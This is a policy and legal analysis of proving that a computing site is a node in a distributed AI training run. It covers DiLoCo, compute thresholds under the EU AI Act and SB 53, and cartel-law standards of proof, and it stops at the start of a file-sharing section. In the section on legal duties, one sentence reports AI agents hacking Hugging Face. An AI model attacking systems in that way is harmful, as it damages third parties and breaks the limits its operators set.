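# Proving That a Computing Site Is Part of a Distributed AI Training Run

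## What a node is, and why finding one proves little

A distributed training run trains one artificial intelligence (AI) model on hardware at several distant sites. Until recently, developers trained each large model in a single data centre, so a government that wanted to know who was training such models could look for large data centres. Newer methods can train a model across small, distant sites connected by ordinary broadband. Some AI laws impose duties on a developer only when the total computing used in a run exceeds a threshold. A regulator who finds one small site may therefore have to establish that it belongs to a larger run, how large that run is, and who is responsible for it.

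The hardware at such a site is a node, meaning a self-contained set of computing hardware that may work alone or with others. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for a unit of a larger dispersed network. That definition suits Rahman's simulation of distributed runs, but an inspector who used it would be assuming that the site belongs to a network, which is the point in dispute.

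### Training a model and running one

The most important part of a node is the accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of AI. Specialists often measure computing power in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100 accelerator. A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. The chips measure how badly the model predicts a batch of text, shift the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeat with the next batch. Running a finished model involves only the prediction and leaves the parameters unchanged.

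The unit for this work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A standard formula, which Rahman also uses, puts the total for a training run at 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text. Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in computing, estimates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that the correction takes twice as many FLOPs as the prediction. Running a model on a token therefore takes about a third as many FLOPs as training it on one.

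The gap in hardware is far wider, because training has to process trillions of tokens in weeks or months. According to an opinion article in Observer by someone who works on distributed training, one server with eight chips can run Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but Meta needed more than 16,000 of the same chips to train it. A room with a dozen or so accelerators is therefore enough to run a very large model for customers.

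During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at a given moment, often with the extra state needed to resume. A checkpoint lets a run recover from a crash and lets new hardware join partway through.

### Why one building is no longer necessary

No single chip could train a large model in a reasonable time, so developers divide the data. In data parallelism, each group of accelerators holds a complete copy of the model and computes a correction to the parameters from a different portion of the text. The groups then exchange these corrections (synchronisation), average them and apply the average to every copy, so that all the copies are identical before the next portion.

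The difficulty is the amount of data the groups must send. A correction contains one number for every parameter, and conventional training sends it at every step. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) compares the 3.2 terabits a second that data-centre links can carry between machines with the 500 megabits to 4 gigabits a second available between the project's scattered sites. In a more extreme example, Epoch AI calculated that each update to DeepSeek v3, a model with 671 billion parameters, would take about eight days over a home connection that uploads at 60 megabits a second. Training the model took about 235,000 updates, so the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

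The method that changed this is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. Every node starts from the same parameters, θ. Each then trains alone on its own data for H ordinary steps, where H may be several hundred, and ends with its own version, θᵢ. Only at that point do the nodes communicate. They average the changes that each has made,

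Δ = (1/k) Σᵢ (θ − θᵢ)

where k is the number of nodes, and a second optimiser (a rule that turns a correction into new parameters) uses Δ to update the shared θ. The new θ goes back to every node and the next round begins. If H is 500, the nodes communicate 500 times less than they would by synchronising at every step.

In the first tests, DiLoCo with eight workers and a model of 150 million parameters reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for conventional training with the same amount of data and computing. Perplexity measures prediction error on unseen text, so lower is better. Increasing the interval between exchanges from 50 steps to 1,000 worsened the result by only 2.9 per cent. But no model in these tests exceeded 400 million parameters, and larger runs have since shown a penalty. Epoch AI interprets later scaling experiments as showing that going from one node to eight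 is equivalent to cutting the training computing by a factor of 1.5. A developer who can afford one large site will usually prefer it. The penalty is bearable for a developer who can't afford one or would rather not use one, and compressing the exchanged corrections has since reduced the load on the network further.

Plain DiLoCo still requires every node to hold the whole model. Cruz's *Orion-100B*, a developer's account of its own 2026 demonstration, describes an alternative in which a model of 100 billion parameters was split into 16 consecutive stages, with one accelerator per stage. Three such chains, 48 chips in all, worked together from five data centres in the United States. The developer stopped the run because of cost after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens, so it shows that the system works but provides little evidence about the quality of a finished model. A node in a distributed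 run may therefore hold only a slice of a model, which would be useless on its own.

### Distributed and decentralised runs

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, complain that policy debates conflate training that a central entity coordinates across its distant sites with training on hardware that a community supplies, with no central entity in charge. They reserve "distributed" for the first. For convenience, this report uses the word for any run on distant sites and treats the decentralised run, whose nodes belong to many independent contributors with little or no central control, as a special case. A central coordinator is likely to have records and gives a regulator someone to address. With a loose group of contributors, there may be no records and no one to address, although Kryś and colleagues note that no training protocol is fully decentralised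 yet.

Large laboratories already train models lawfully across several data centres. Kryś and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, though the distances between the sites are not public. The main reason is electricity. The largest runs draw well over 100 megawatts, and forecasts for 2030 reach 5 gigawatts, which is hard to obtain in one place. Another reason is reliability. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a form of distributed training in which groups of chips do not wait for one another, so the rest keep working when one group fails. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, the share of time spent on useful work rose from 40 per cent with a single group to 86 per cent with sixteen. If an inspector finds software of this family on a machine, it may therefore be there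 for a legitimate purpose.

Two decentralised runs stand out because their organisers documented them in detail. Prime Intellect, a start-up, organised INTELLECT-1 with hardware from contributors it had approved in advance. Covenant-72B let anyone with suitable hardware take part and used a blockchain to coordinate and reward the contributors (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). The totals in the last row come from Epoch AI for INTELLECT-1 and from Rahman for Covenant-72B.

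| | INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Covenant-72B (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion |
| Training text | 1 trillion tokens | about 1.1 trillion tokens |
| Contributors over the whole run | 30 | at least 70 |
| Most nodes at one time | 14 | 20 contributing per round |
| Typical node | 8 H100s | 8 B200s (a newer Nvidia chip) or more |
| Total computing | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP |

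INTELLECT-1 ran for 42 days across five countries on three continents. It began with four nodes and grew as others joined, each first downloading a checkpoint from a node already in the run. Covenant-72B's membership changed even more freely. Software scored each contribution and chose up to 20 per round, with an average of 16.9. The figure of 70 contributors is a minimum because Lidin and colleagues counted blockchain identifiers, which can change hands. Even a run's organisers may therefore not know exactly who took part.

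Covenant-72B scored respectably on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 67.1 per cent against 65.6 for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained centrally on nearly twice as much text. According to the newsletter issue *ImportAI 449*, people would have been pleased to use Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but it looks a little old-fashioned in 2026. Orion-100B has more parameters, but by the 6 × N × D formula, its two days of training used less than a seven-hundredth of the computation that Covenant-72B's training did.

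### What the discovery of a node leaves open

Rahman stated in May 2026 that a regulator who has identified a node may still be unable to prove that it is part of a distributed training operation. The way DiLoCo works largely explains why. Between exchanges, a node trains a complete model on local data, just as a lone node would. In INTELLECT-1, each of these periods lasted about 38 minutes. The chips are the same ones a business would buy for its own purposes, and the connection may be an ordinary one.

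A node can also contribute without training anything. Developers now improve models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts at a problem and training reinforces the better ones. INTELLECT-2, a later Prime Intellect project, used more than 800 nodes, and producing the attempts took four times as much computing as training the model. An inspector at a site that produced attempts could have watched a model answering questions, correctly concluded that the chips were not training anything, and missed that the site was contributing to a training run.

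But Rahman also says that physically inspecting even a single node can yield evidence that exposes the wider operation. This is compatible with the earlier point, because locating a node shows only that someone has the hardware. Whether searching it reveals more depends on what the node has stored, whom it has communicated with and what records other people keep about it.

How much this matters depends partly on how large such runs can become. Epoch AI thinks that training models at the frontier, the most advanced scale, is technically feasible over the internet, but that decentralised developers are unlikely to gather enough computing for it this decade. At the end of 2025, their largest runs used about a thousandth of the computing behind a frontier model such as xAI's Grok 4. Decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier training, and if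 both rates held, the gap would close in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will hold, because developers would need to find the additional hardware. Its comparisons with Folding@home, a volunteer protein-research project, and the Bitcoin network suggest that today's networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. The two runs in the table suggest growth slower than twentyfold a year, though two runs are too few to establish a trend. Covenant-72B used eight times the computing of INTELLECT-1, and its report appeared some sixteen months after INTELLECT-1 finished.

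Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research the governance of computing, are even less worried. In *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, they argue that only about a dozen companies own data centres capable of frontier training, so governments have a short list to watch however many sites those companies use. This is persuasive for frontier training but less so for a legal threshold well below the frontier, such as the 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act. Epoch AI calculates that a network with the peak power of Folding@home could perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, twice that threshold, although Kryś and colleagues warn that such raw capacity does not translate directly into AI training. Epoch AI's forecast also covers only hardware pooled from many contributors, not a single well-funded owner who spreads chips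 over many small sites.

### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, an inspector finds 16 H100 chips in a rented unit with a business broadband connection. The small company leasing the unit says it adapts models for clients.

The hardware is consistent with the company's account. Adapting a model, or fine-tuning, means training an existing model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, so training on the chips and checkpoints on the disks would both be normal. On Rahman's figures, 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory and can perform at most 15.84 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at 16-bit precision, a common number format in training. Real training achieves less; INTELLECT-1 used between 36 and 41 per cent of its chips' capacity. At 40 per cent, the unit could in principle repeat the 14.8-billion-token fine-tuning that turned Covenant-72B into a chat model in about twelve days, which is a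 plausible job for a small firm with paying clients.

Other explanations fit as well. The company may be running models for customers, or renting its chips to strangers without knowing how they are used. Or the unit may be one node of a distributed run, with twice as many H100s as a typical node of INTELLECT-1. It would need about fifty years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold, if it worked alone at 40 per cent of capacity, so nearly all of any run above that threshold must have taken place elsewhere.

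## What the law requires a regulator to prove

The AI laws now on the books attach their duties to a model and to whoever develops or supplies it. Owning 16 accelerators, or lending them to someone else's training run, breaches none of the enacted laws discussed below. To hold anyone responsible for an unreported run, the inspector in the invented case would have to prove six facts:

1. The node did work that counts towards training a model.
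2. Other nodes did work for the same model.
3. The total computing for that model exceeds the legal threshold.
4. A particular person is the model's developer or, in the European term, its provider.
5. The law applies to that person.
6. The person had whatever knowledge or fault the penalty requires.

When a developer reports its own run, it supplies most of these facts, and nobody needs to find a node. The list matters when no one has reported the run. Different items on the list also need different evidence. For example, measuring a chip's activity may show that it is training, but can't identify the developer.

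The regulator must also prove the breach. The agency's own files may be enough to prove a failure to notify, but every duty has its own conditions. Everyone knew that OpenAI had developed the agents that hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but California said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold in its AI law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

### Computing that counts as training

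The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", its category for the most advanced models. Article 51(2) assesses a model by "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training". An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains what counts towards that amount. The guidelines set out how the Commission will enforce the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

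The Commission generally counts all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes generating synthetic data, meaning training material that a model has written, unless the data are publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computing for all 100 counts. The rule seems to cover the INTELLECT-2 sites that only produced attempts at problems. For models outside the systemic-risk category, however, the Commission counts only computing that contributes directly to changes in the parameters. Work at a site that only produces attempts could therefore count towards the higher European threshold but not the lower one.

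The computing total in California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. Here too, a regulator could argue that a node's computing counts even though its chips never changed a parameter.

The Commission excludes three kinds of computing from the legal total: evaluations, exploratory research that helps only through what people learn from it, and the training of a "parent" model from which a new model learns. An inspector could therefore prove that a node was training something and still have nothing to add to the total.

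### When separate work belongs to one model

The European Commission's guidance largely rules out the argument that each node in a DiLoCo run was training a small model of its own, which an operator might make because the nodes hold different parameters between exchanges. In the Commission's view, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities, and anything the provider later does to the model, or has others do on its behalf, belongs to the same model. Where a developer makes a model by merging or averaging parameters, the computing that trained the combined parameters counts towards the total. DiLoCo averages parameters, so if a run is divided among twenty sites, the training computing at all of them counts towards one total.

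The law can address compute structuring, which means splitting computing work so that each part stays below a legal threshold. But the regulator still needs evidence that the separate parts contributed to training one model.

When someone other than the original provider modifies a model, the Commission's working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that trained the original. If so, the modifier becomes the provider of the modified model, with duties limited to the modification. If the modifier can't be expected to know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model is in the systemic-risk category, and a third of 10²³ FLOP otherwise.

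This test determines whether the invented company's account, if true, keeps it outside the Act. Fine-tuning like that used to turn Covenant-72B into a chat model takes a little over one per cent of the computing used to train the original. The 16 chips, running at 40 per cent of capacity, would have to work on that model for nearly ten months to reach a third of the original computing. Where the fixed amounts apply, the same chips would need about 17 years to reach the amount for a model with systemic risk, but only two months for an ordinary model. A small firm could therefore become a provider through one long project without taking part in a distributed run.

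SB 53 has no equivalent test. It adds the computing used for a developer's later modifications to that of the original run, but a person counts as a "frontier developer" only if that person "has used, or intends to use" computing on the scale of the threshold. A company that lightly adapts someone else's very large model has not used that much computing itself.

### The thresholds and the European presumption

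Under Article 51(2), a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is "presumed to have high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches the threshold or the provider learns that it will.

The presumption about a model's capabilities takes effect only once the total training compute is known, so it doesn't help a regulator establish that total. After that, it spares the regulator from having to prove what the model can do. The provider may argue that the model lacks the presumed capabilities, but the Commission puts the burden of producing evidence on the provider and expects "sufficiently substantiated arguments manifestly calling into question this presumption". Safety measures that the provider has taken or plans to take don't qualify, and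 the provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments.

Article 51 also lets the Commission place a model in the systemic-risk category by its own decision, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of other models in the category. This route is attractive when the computing is spread across several sites, because it needs no proof that training passed 10²⁵ FLOP. But the Commission would need to know a good deal about the model, and an inspector at a computing site may know nothing about it. The provider's extra duties also begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision, whereas they begin as soon as a model crosses the threshold.

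The EU has a lower threshold for classing a model as general-purpose than for classing it as a systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the model was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or produce images or video from text. Providers of general-purpose models must supply documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, with some exemptions for free and open-source releases. On the totals given earlier, INTELLECT-1 falls below this threshold, while Covenant-72B used almost five times the threshold amount, or about a twentieth of the systemic-risk threshold.

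Under California's SB 53, a "frontier model" is a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the higher of the two European thresholds. The law has no presumption about capabilities and needs none, because its duties depend only on the amount of computing.

### Why the host is often not the regulated person

Under Article 3(3) of the AI Act, a provider is a person or body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and "places it on the market" under its own name or trademark, whether or not users pay. The European Commission gives the example of actor A, which is the provider if it has actor B develop a model on its behalf and then supplies the model itself. A company that trains a model for a client in a rented unit is in B's position, and a company that only rents out chips is even further from being a provider.

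SB 53 leads to a similar result in different words. It defines a frontier developer as someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing. The host of one small node has used only a small fraction of that amount. An organiser who started the run on other people's chips has a much weaker defence, since "initiated" fits that role and the statute does not require the developer to own the hardware. But the statute does not define "used" either, so it is unclear whether anyone would meet the definition if every contributor supplied a fraction of the computing and nobody clearly directed the whole run.

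New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that RAISE, like California's SB 53, imposes obligations only on model developers. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would also have imposed obligations on auditors and companies that supply computing. Under that bill, a regulator could have acted against some hosts for breaching their own duties, without first identifying the developer.

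This matters less when a company spreads a run over its own sites, because the host and the developer are then the same business, and finding one site gives the regulator a likely respondent. The regulator must still establish what the company trained and how much computing it used. That is harder with corporate groups, because SB 53 adds together the revenues of affiliates (companies under common control) when it determines whether a developer is large, but has no matching rule for their computing. If several affiliates each ran some of the nodes, the regulator would have to show that one of them initiated the run and used the whole amount, or persuade a court to treat the group as one developer.

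In a decentralised run, the host may be a volunteer who knows little about the other participants. Under the Commission's guidelines, when different individuals or organisations develop a model together, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the collaboration itself, depending on the case. Prime Intellect is the obvious candidate for INTELLECT-1. The provider of Covenant-72B is harder to identify because membership was open. A regulator would probably look at who wrote and ran the software that selected contributors, and at who released the finished model.

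Release is the more useful of these clues under European law, because the definition of a provider depends on placing the model on the market. Someone has to publish a model for others to use it, even if no one managed its training. But a node is most likely to be worth finding while the run is still going on, and at that point there is no publisher to pursue. Treating every volunteer as a provider would be a poor remedy. The owner of eight chips is more useful to the regulator as a witness, because they can't assess the risks of a model that dozens of other people are also training, and often can't stop the run.

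### Where the law applies and what the person knew

Whether the European rules apply depends mainly on where a model is supplied, so the location of a node has little bearing. The rules cover any provider that places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever the provider is established. Using chips in Lyon doesn't bring a model under these duties if nobody supplies it in the Union. The Commission also treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the Union. If the original developer has clearly excluded the Union market, a company that builds the model into a product for that market becomes the provider instead.

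Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For newer models, the Commission expects providers to notify it before training ends if they can foresee crossing the threshold. A regulator who finds a node partway through a run would then need evidence of how much computing the organisers had set aside and whether they meant to supply the model in Europe.

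California's SB 53 requires any frontier developer to publish a basic report when it releases a model and to report serious safety incidents. But the Act's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Only the Attorney General can sue for them. A volunteer project that passed 10²⁶ operations would therefore have duties under the Act but would not face those penalties.

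Article 101 of the AI Act allows the Commission to fine a provider that acted intentionally or negligently, so the Commission need not prove actual knowledge. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the power to fine began on 2 August 2026. The Commission considers that large training runs take planning, so providers can estimate the total computation before they start. Providers that expect to stay below the threshold must keep monitoring their computation. This reasoning suits a company that allocates its own chips. The organiser of an open run, where hardware joins and leaves unpredictably, can more plausibly claim that the total was unexpected, but not that it had no reason to keep count.

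Under SB 53, the developer's state of mind matters mainly for false statements. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts any statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The penalty for failing to publish a required document has no such exception.

### Rules based on the chips themselves

A law can also attach duties to hardware. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025, called for reports on large computing clusters as well as on very large models. Its interim definition of a cluster covered only machines in a single data centre, joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits a second, with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. The unit in the invented case has about one six-thousandth of that capacity. Even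 ten thousand such units would have fallen outside the definition if they were in separate buildings rather than one data centre.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) take nearly the opposite approach in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival, and they propose an agreement led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and prohibit concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. The draft calls such a concentration a "covered chip cluster", and its definition includes chips "networked to perform workloads together", so the distance between chips does not exempt them.

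The hypothetical unit, with exactly 16 H100s, would be lawful on its own. If it were working jointly with even one more H100 in another city, the two sites would form a covered cluster. The inspector would have to prove the connection between the sites, but not what the chips were training, how much computing the run had used or who would release the model.

The proposal's training thresholds are so low that a single node could reach one without being connected to any other site. At 40 per cent of capacity, the 16 chips would pass 10²² FLOP in about 18 days, so the company might need approval for one long fine-tuning job. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B would both have needed approval. Scher and colleagues accept that there is no political will for such an agreement. The proposal's definitions are useful here mainly as a contrast with laws that depend on a run's total size.

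| Rule | What triggers the duty | On whom it falls | Does a single node matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | As an indication, more than 10²³ FLOP and output in language, images or video | The provider that places the model on the EU market | As evidence; a long modification project may also make its operator a provider |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or a decision by the Commission | The same provider | As evidence of the larger run |
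| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | The developer; penalties only above $500 million in revenue | As evidence of the larger run |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Development of a frontier model | The developer | As evidence of the larger run |
| US Executive Order 14110, rescinded | A cluster in one data centre with a capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second | Whoever acquired, developed or possessed the cluster | Only if the node is itself that large |
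| Proposed agreement, training limits | Approval above 10²² FLOP; ban above 10²⁴ | States, and through their laws the developers | Yes, it could pass the lower limit alone |
| Proposed agreement, chip limit | More than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities | States, and through their laws the holders of chips | Yes, if it exceeds the limit alone or with chips elsewhere |

### Changes under discussion

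US states have acted first. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI. On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations for a stricter regime. These include baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development.

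If standards applied to every AI company, a regulator could enforce them without proving that a run had passed 10²⁶ operations, although it would still have to identify the company. But these are recommendations, and legislators could not introduce bills before 7 December.

The European Union's threshold is easier to change than California's. The European Commission can adjust the 10²⁵ figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, but only the Legislature can change California's threshold. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments to SB 53 removed the Attorney General's power to adjust a definition by regulation. The law instead requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027.

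That review must consider "external verifiability", with the aim of finding definitions "that are verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". The present definition is hard for outside parties to verify when a run is distributed, because an inspector at one site can observe only that site's share, while the developer can work out the total from its own records.

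## The standard of proof and how joint participation is inferred

How much evidence a regulator needs depends on what it wants to do. It needs much less to ask more questions than to impose a fine. The standard of proof is how certain a decision-maker must be before finding a fact. The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence doesn't meet that standard, and it normally lies with the side making the accusation.

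| Setting | How sure the decision-maker must be | AI rules that lead there |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an inquiry | There is a good reason to look further | All of them |
| Civil penalty in the United States | The facts are more likely true than not | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act |
| Administrative fine in the EU | No plausible innocent explanation remains, and any doubt favours the accused | The AI Act |
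| Criminal conviction | No reasonable doubt remains | None of the enacted laws described above, for an unreported run |
| Accusation between states | No fixed level, but a graver charge needs more | The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose |

### From suspicion to penalty

Under Article 90 of the AI Act, a panel of independent experts may alert the Commission when it has reason to suspect that a model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. That suspicion needs some basis, and courts can be strict with investigators whose requests are too broad. In *AF Holdings, LLC v. Does 1*, an American copyright case, AF Holdings wanted five internet providers to name the subscribers behind 1,058 internet addresses that it said had shared its film. A federal appeals court held that anyone who wants to compel such disclosure must at least believe in good faith that the answers will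 help in the case at hand (Tatel, 2014). AF Holdings had sued in the District of Columbia, but three of the five providers had no customers there, and only one of the 400 Comcast subscribers on its list appeared to live there. A commercial service could have estimated the addresses' locations for $8 per thousand.

A public agency usually has wider powers than a private litigant, but the same reasoning applies to a search for nodes. A demand for the records of every business that had downloaded a particular training program would face the same objection. A request about one unit with 16 H100s, made after the company had failed to name any client, would be much easier to defend.

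A US federal court will also dismiss a civil complaint before trial if it does not make the claim plausible. *How Do You Know It Was Me?*, a comment in the Cardozo Law Review, explains that a plausible claim need not be probable, but the facts alleged must be more than merely consistent with the defendant's liability. California's Attorney General would probably sue under SB 53 in a state court, which has its own rules about complaints, so the federal test is only a comparison.

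The European standard for fines is probably higher. The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models is new, so the best guide is competition law, where the Commission has imposed fines for decades and the same courts review them. The accused company in a competition case is presumed innocent, and a judgment summarised by the legal research site Lexploria also gives it the benefit of any doubt.

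The criminal standard matters least for an unreported run, because the AI Act relies on fines by the Commission, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely on civil penalties. A prosecution would more likely concern something else the inspector found, such as smuggled chips. But an agency that expects a prosecution has to collect its evidence with the criminal standard in mind from the start.

States that make an agreement can set their own standard of proof. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists what governments might check about one another's AI work, including how many chips are in use, where they are and how much energy they consume. It does not propose a standard for how sure a government should be before accusing another of a violation.

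### When similar conduct is evidence of a plan

The activity at each site of a distributed run may look ordinary. Competition authorities face a similar difficulty with cartels, in which rival firms secretly agree on prices or market shares. Two firms that raise their prices in the same week may have agreed to do so, or may both be responding to the same increase in costs.

The European Court of Justice held in *A Ahlstrom Osakeyhtio and others v Commission* (1993) that parallel conduct proves collusion only if collusion is "the only plausible explanation". The case concerned wood pulp producers who had announced similar prices at similar times. The Court found that the way the pulp market worked could also explain these announcements, since buyers wanted to know prices in advance and producers quickly learned what their rivals were charging.

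American courts reason similarly. The plausibility rule for federal complaints comes from *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), in which customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the claim because each company had good reasons of its own not to expand into the others' territories.

A regulator who has found several similar nodes must therefore consider innocent explanations for the similarity. Suppose the inspector in the invented case learns of another unit, in another city, with the same chips, the same training software and a burst of outgoing traffic every 38 minutes, as in INTELLECT-1. Two unconnected firms would show the same pattern if both had installed a free package that backed up checkpoints at that interval by default. The similarity is a good reason to keep investigating, but it would not support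 a fine.

European courts allow a regulator to meet this test without finding one decisive document. In a leading case, *Aalborg Portland A/S v Commission of the European Communities* (2004), an appeal by six cement producers, the European Court of Justice held that the Commission can infer an agreement from "a number of coincidences and indicia" (circumstantial signs) if, taken together, they have no other plausible explanation. The Court repeated its reason in its 2010 *Lafarge* judgment, as summarised by Lexploria. Members of a cartel meet in secret, often outside the EU, and keep paperwork to a minimum, so even if the regulator finds evidence such as the minutes of a meeting, it will usually be fragmentary.

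A regulator can use the same method to connect nodes, but at least some of the signs must be hard to explain as the work of a fine-tuning business. If such a business would explain each of ten facts as well as joint training would, and would also explain why they occur together, those facts don't help the regulator tell the two apart.

The regulator also cannot assume that a court would make its case as easy to prove as a cartel case. Courts ease the Commission's task in cartel cases because cartels depend on secrecy, but distributed training is lawful and has legitimate uses. A court would have a comparable reason to ease the regulator's task only if the operator had a duty to report the run and concealed it.

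### Connecting one participant with the whole

Even when a common plan clearly existed, an authority must connect each firm to it. Anic was a medium-sized Italian maker of polypropylene, a plastic, with no more than 4.2 per cent of the market. The European Commission accused it of belonging to a cartel whose members met regularly, set target prices and divided sales among themselves.

In *Commission of the European Communities v Anic Partecipazioni SpA* (1999), the European Court of Justice held that the Commission had to show that Anic intended to contribute to the common objectives by its own conduct, and that it either knew what the other firms were doing or planning, or could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk. A firm that meets both conditions is liable for the whole infringement, including what the other firms did, for as long as it took part. A minor role may reduce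 the fine but does not remove the liability. Steptoe's *Single continuous infringement*, a law firm's note on these cases, describes the requirements as an objective link, which is the overall aim, and a subjective link, which is awareness.

The evidence against Anic was much stronger for some years than for others. ICI, another producer, named Anic as a regular participant in the meetings from the end of 1978 or the beginning of 1979, and Anic confirmed this in its pleadings. For the earlier period, the Commission had only Anic's statement that it thought it had joined around the time the meetings began. The court that first heard the case did not regard this as a clear admission, and cut 14 months from the 62 that the Commission had alleged.

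Dates matter just as much for a node. Proof that the 16 chips took part in a run in March does not establish that they did so the previous autumn, when the company might really have been adapting models for clients. At 40 per cent of capacity, the chips perform about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP in a month, so six unproved months would reduce the total the regulator could attribute to the site by nearly 10²³ FLOP. Anic's case also shows that other participants can be better witnesses than the suspect. A contributor elsewhere in the network, or the organiser, may be able to name the site and say when it joined.

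The *Eturas* case of 2016 is closer to a network of computers, because the firms were connected mainly by software. EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas* reproduces the judgment. Many Lithuanian travel agencies sold holidays through an online booking system called E-TURAS. Shortly after noon on 27 August 2009, its administrator announced through the system's internal mailbox that from two o'clock the system would automatically cut any discount above 3 per cent to 3 per cent. The agencies could still offer larger discounts, but only with extra technical steps. Lithuania's competition authority concluded that 30 agencies had joined in fixing discounts, because they had kept using the system without objecting.

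Some of the agencies said that they had never read the message, and others had made no sales through the system. The European Court of Justice ruled that sending the message did not by itself prove that the agencies knew, or ought to have known, what it contained. A national court could presume that they knew if other objective and consistent signs supported that conclusion, as long as the agencies had a realistic opportunity to rebut it. An agency that knew about the cap and did not object could then be presumed to have taken part. But if the authority could not establish that an agency knew, the software's limit on its discounts was not enough to prove that it had taken part.

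A host in a decentralised run may be in a similar position. It installs a program, and the organiser later changes the program's settings or announces a larger model to all contributors. The installed program and an unread announcement would be weak evidence that the host knew it was helping with a run above a legal threshold. A reply to the organiser, or a payment the host claimed for that particular run, would be much stronger evidence.

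*Eturas* also describes how a participant can clear itself. The agencies did not know who else had received the message, so the Court did not expect them to write to every competitor. An agency could object to the administrator, report the scheme to the authorities or show that it had consistently given larger discounts. A host that disconnected its chips on learning the size of a run could respond similarly to a claim that it went along with the plan, although the computing it had already contributed would still be part of the model's total.

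### Internet addresses and file-sharing swarms

American courts have considered many cases in which strangers' computers cooperated over the internet. BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, breaks a large file into pieces, which downloaders pass to one another. The group exchanging a file at any time is called a swarm. Copyright owners can record the internet addresses in a swarm, much as an investigator might record the addresses that communicate with a known node.

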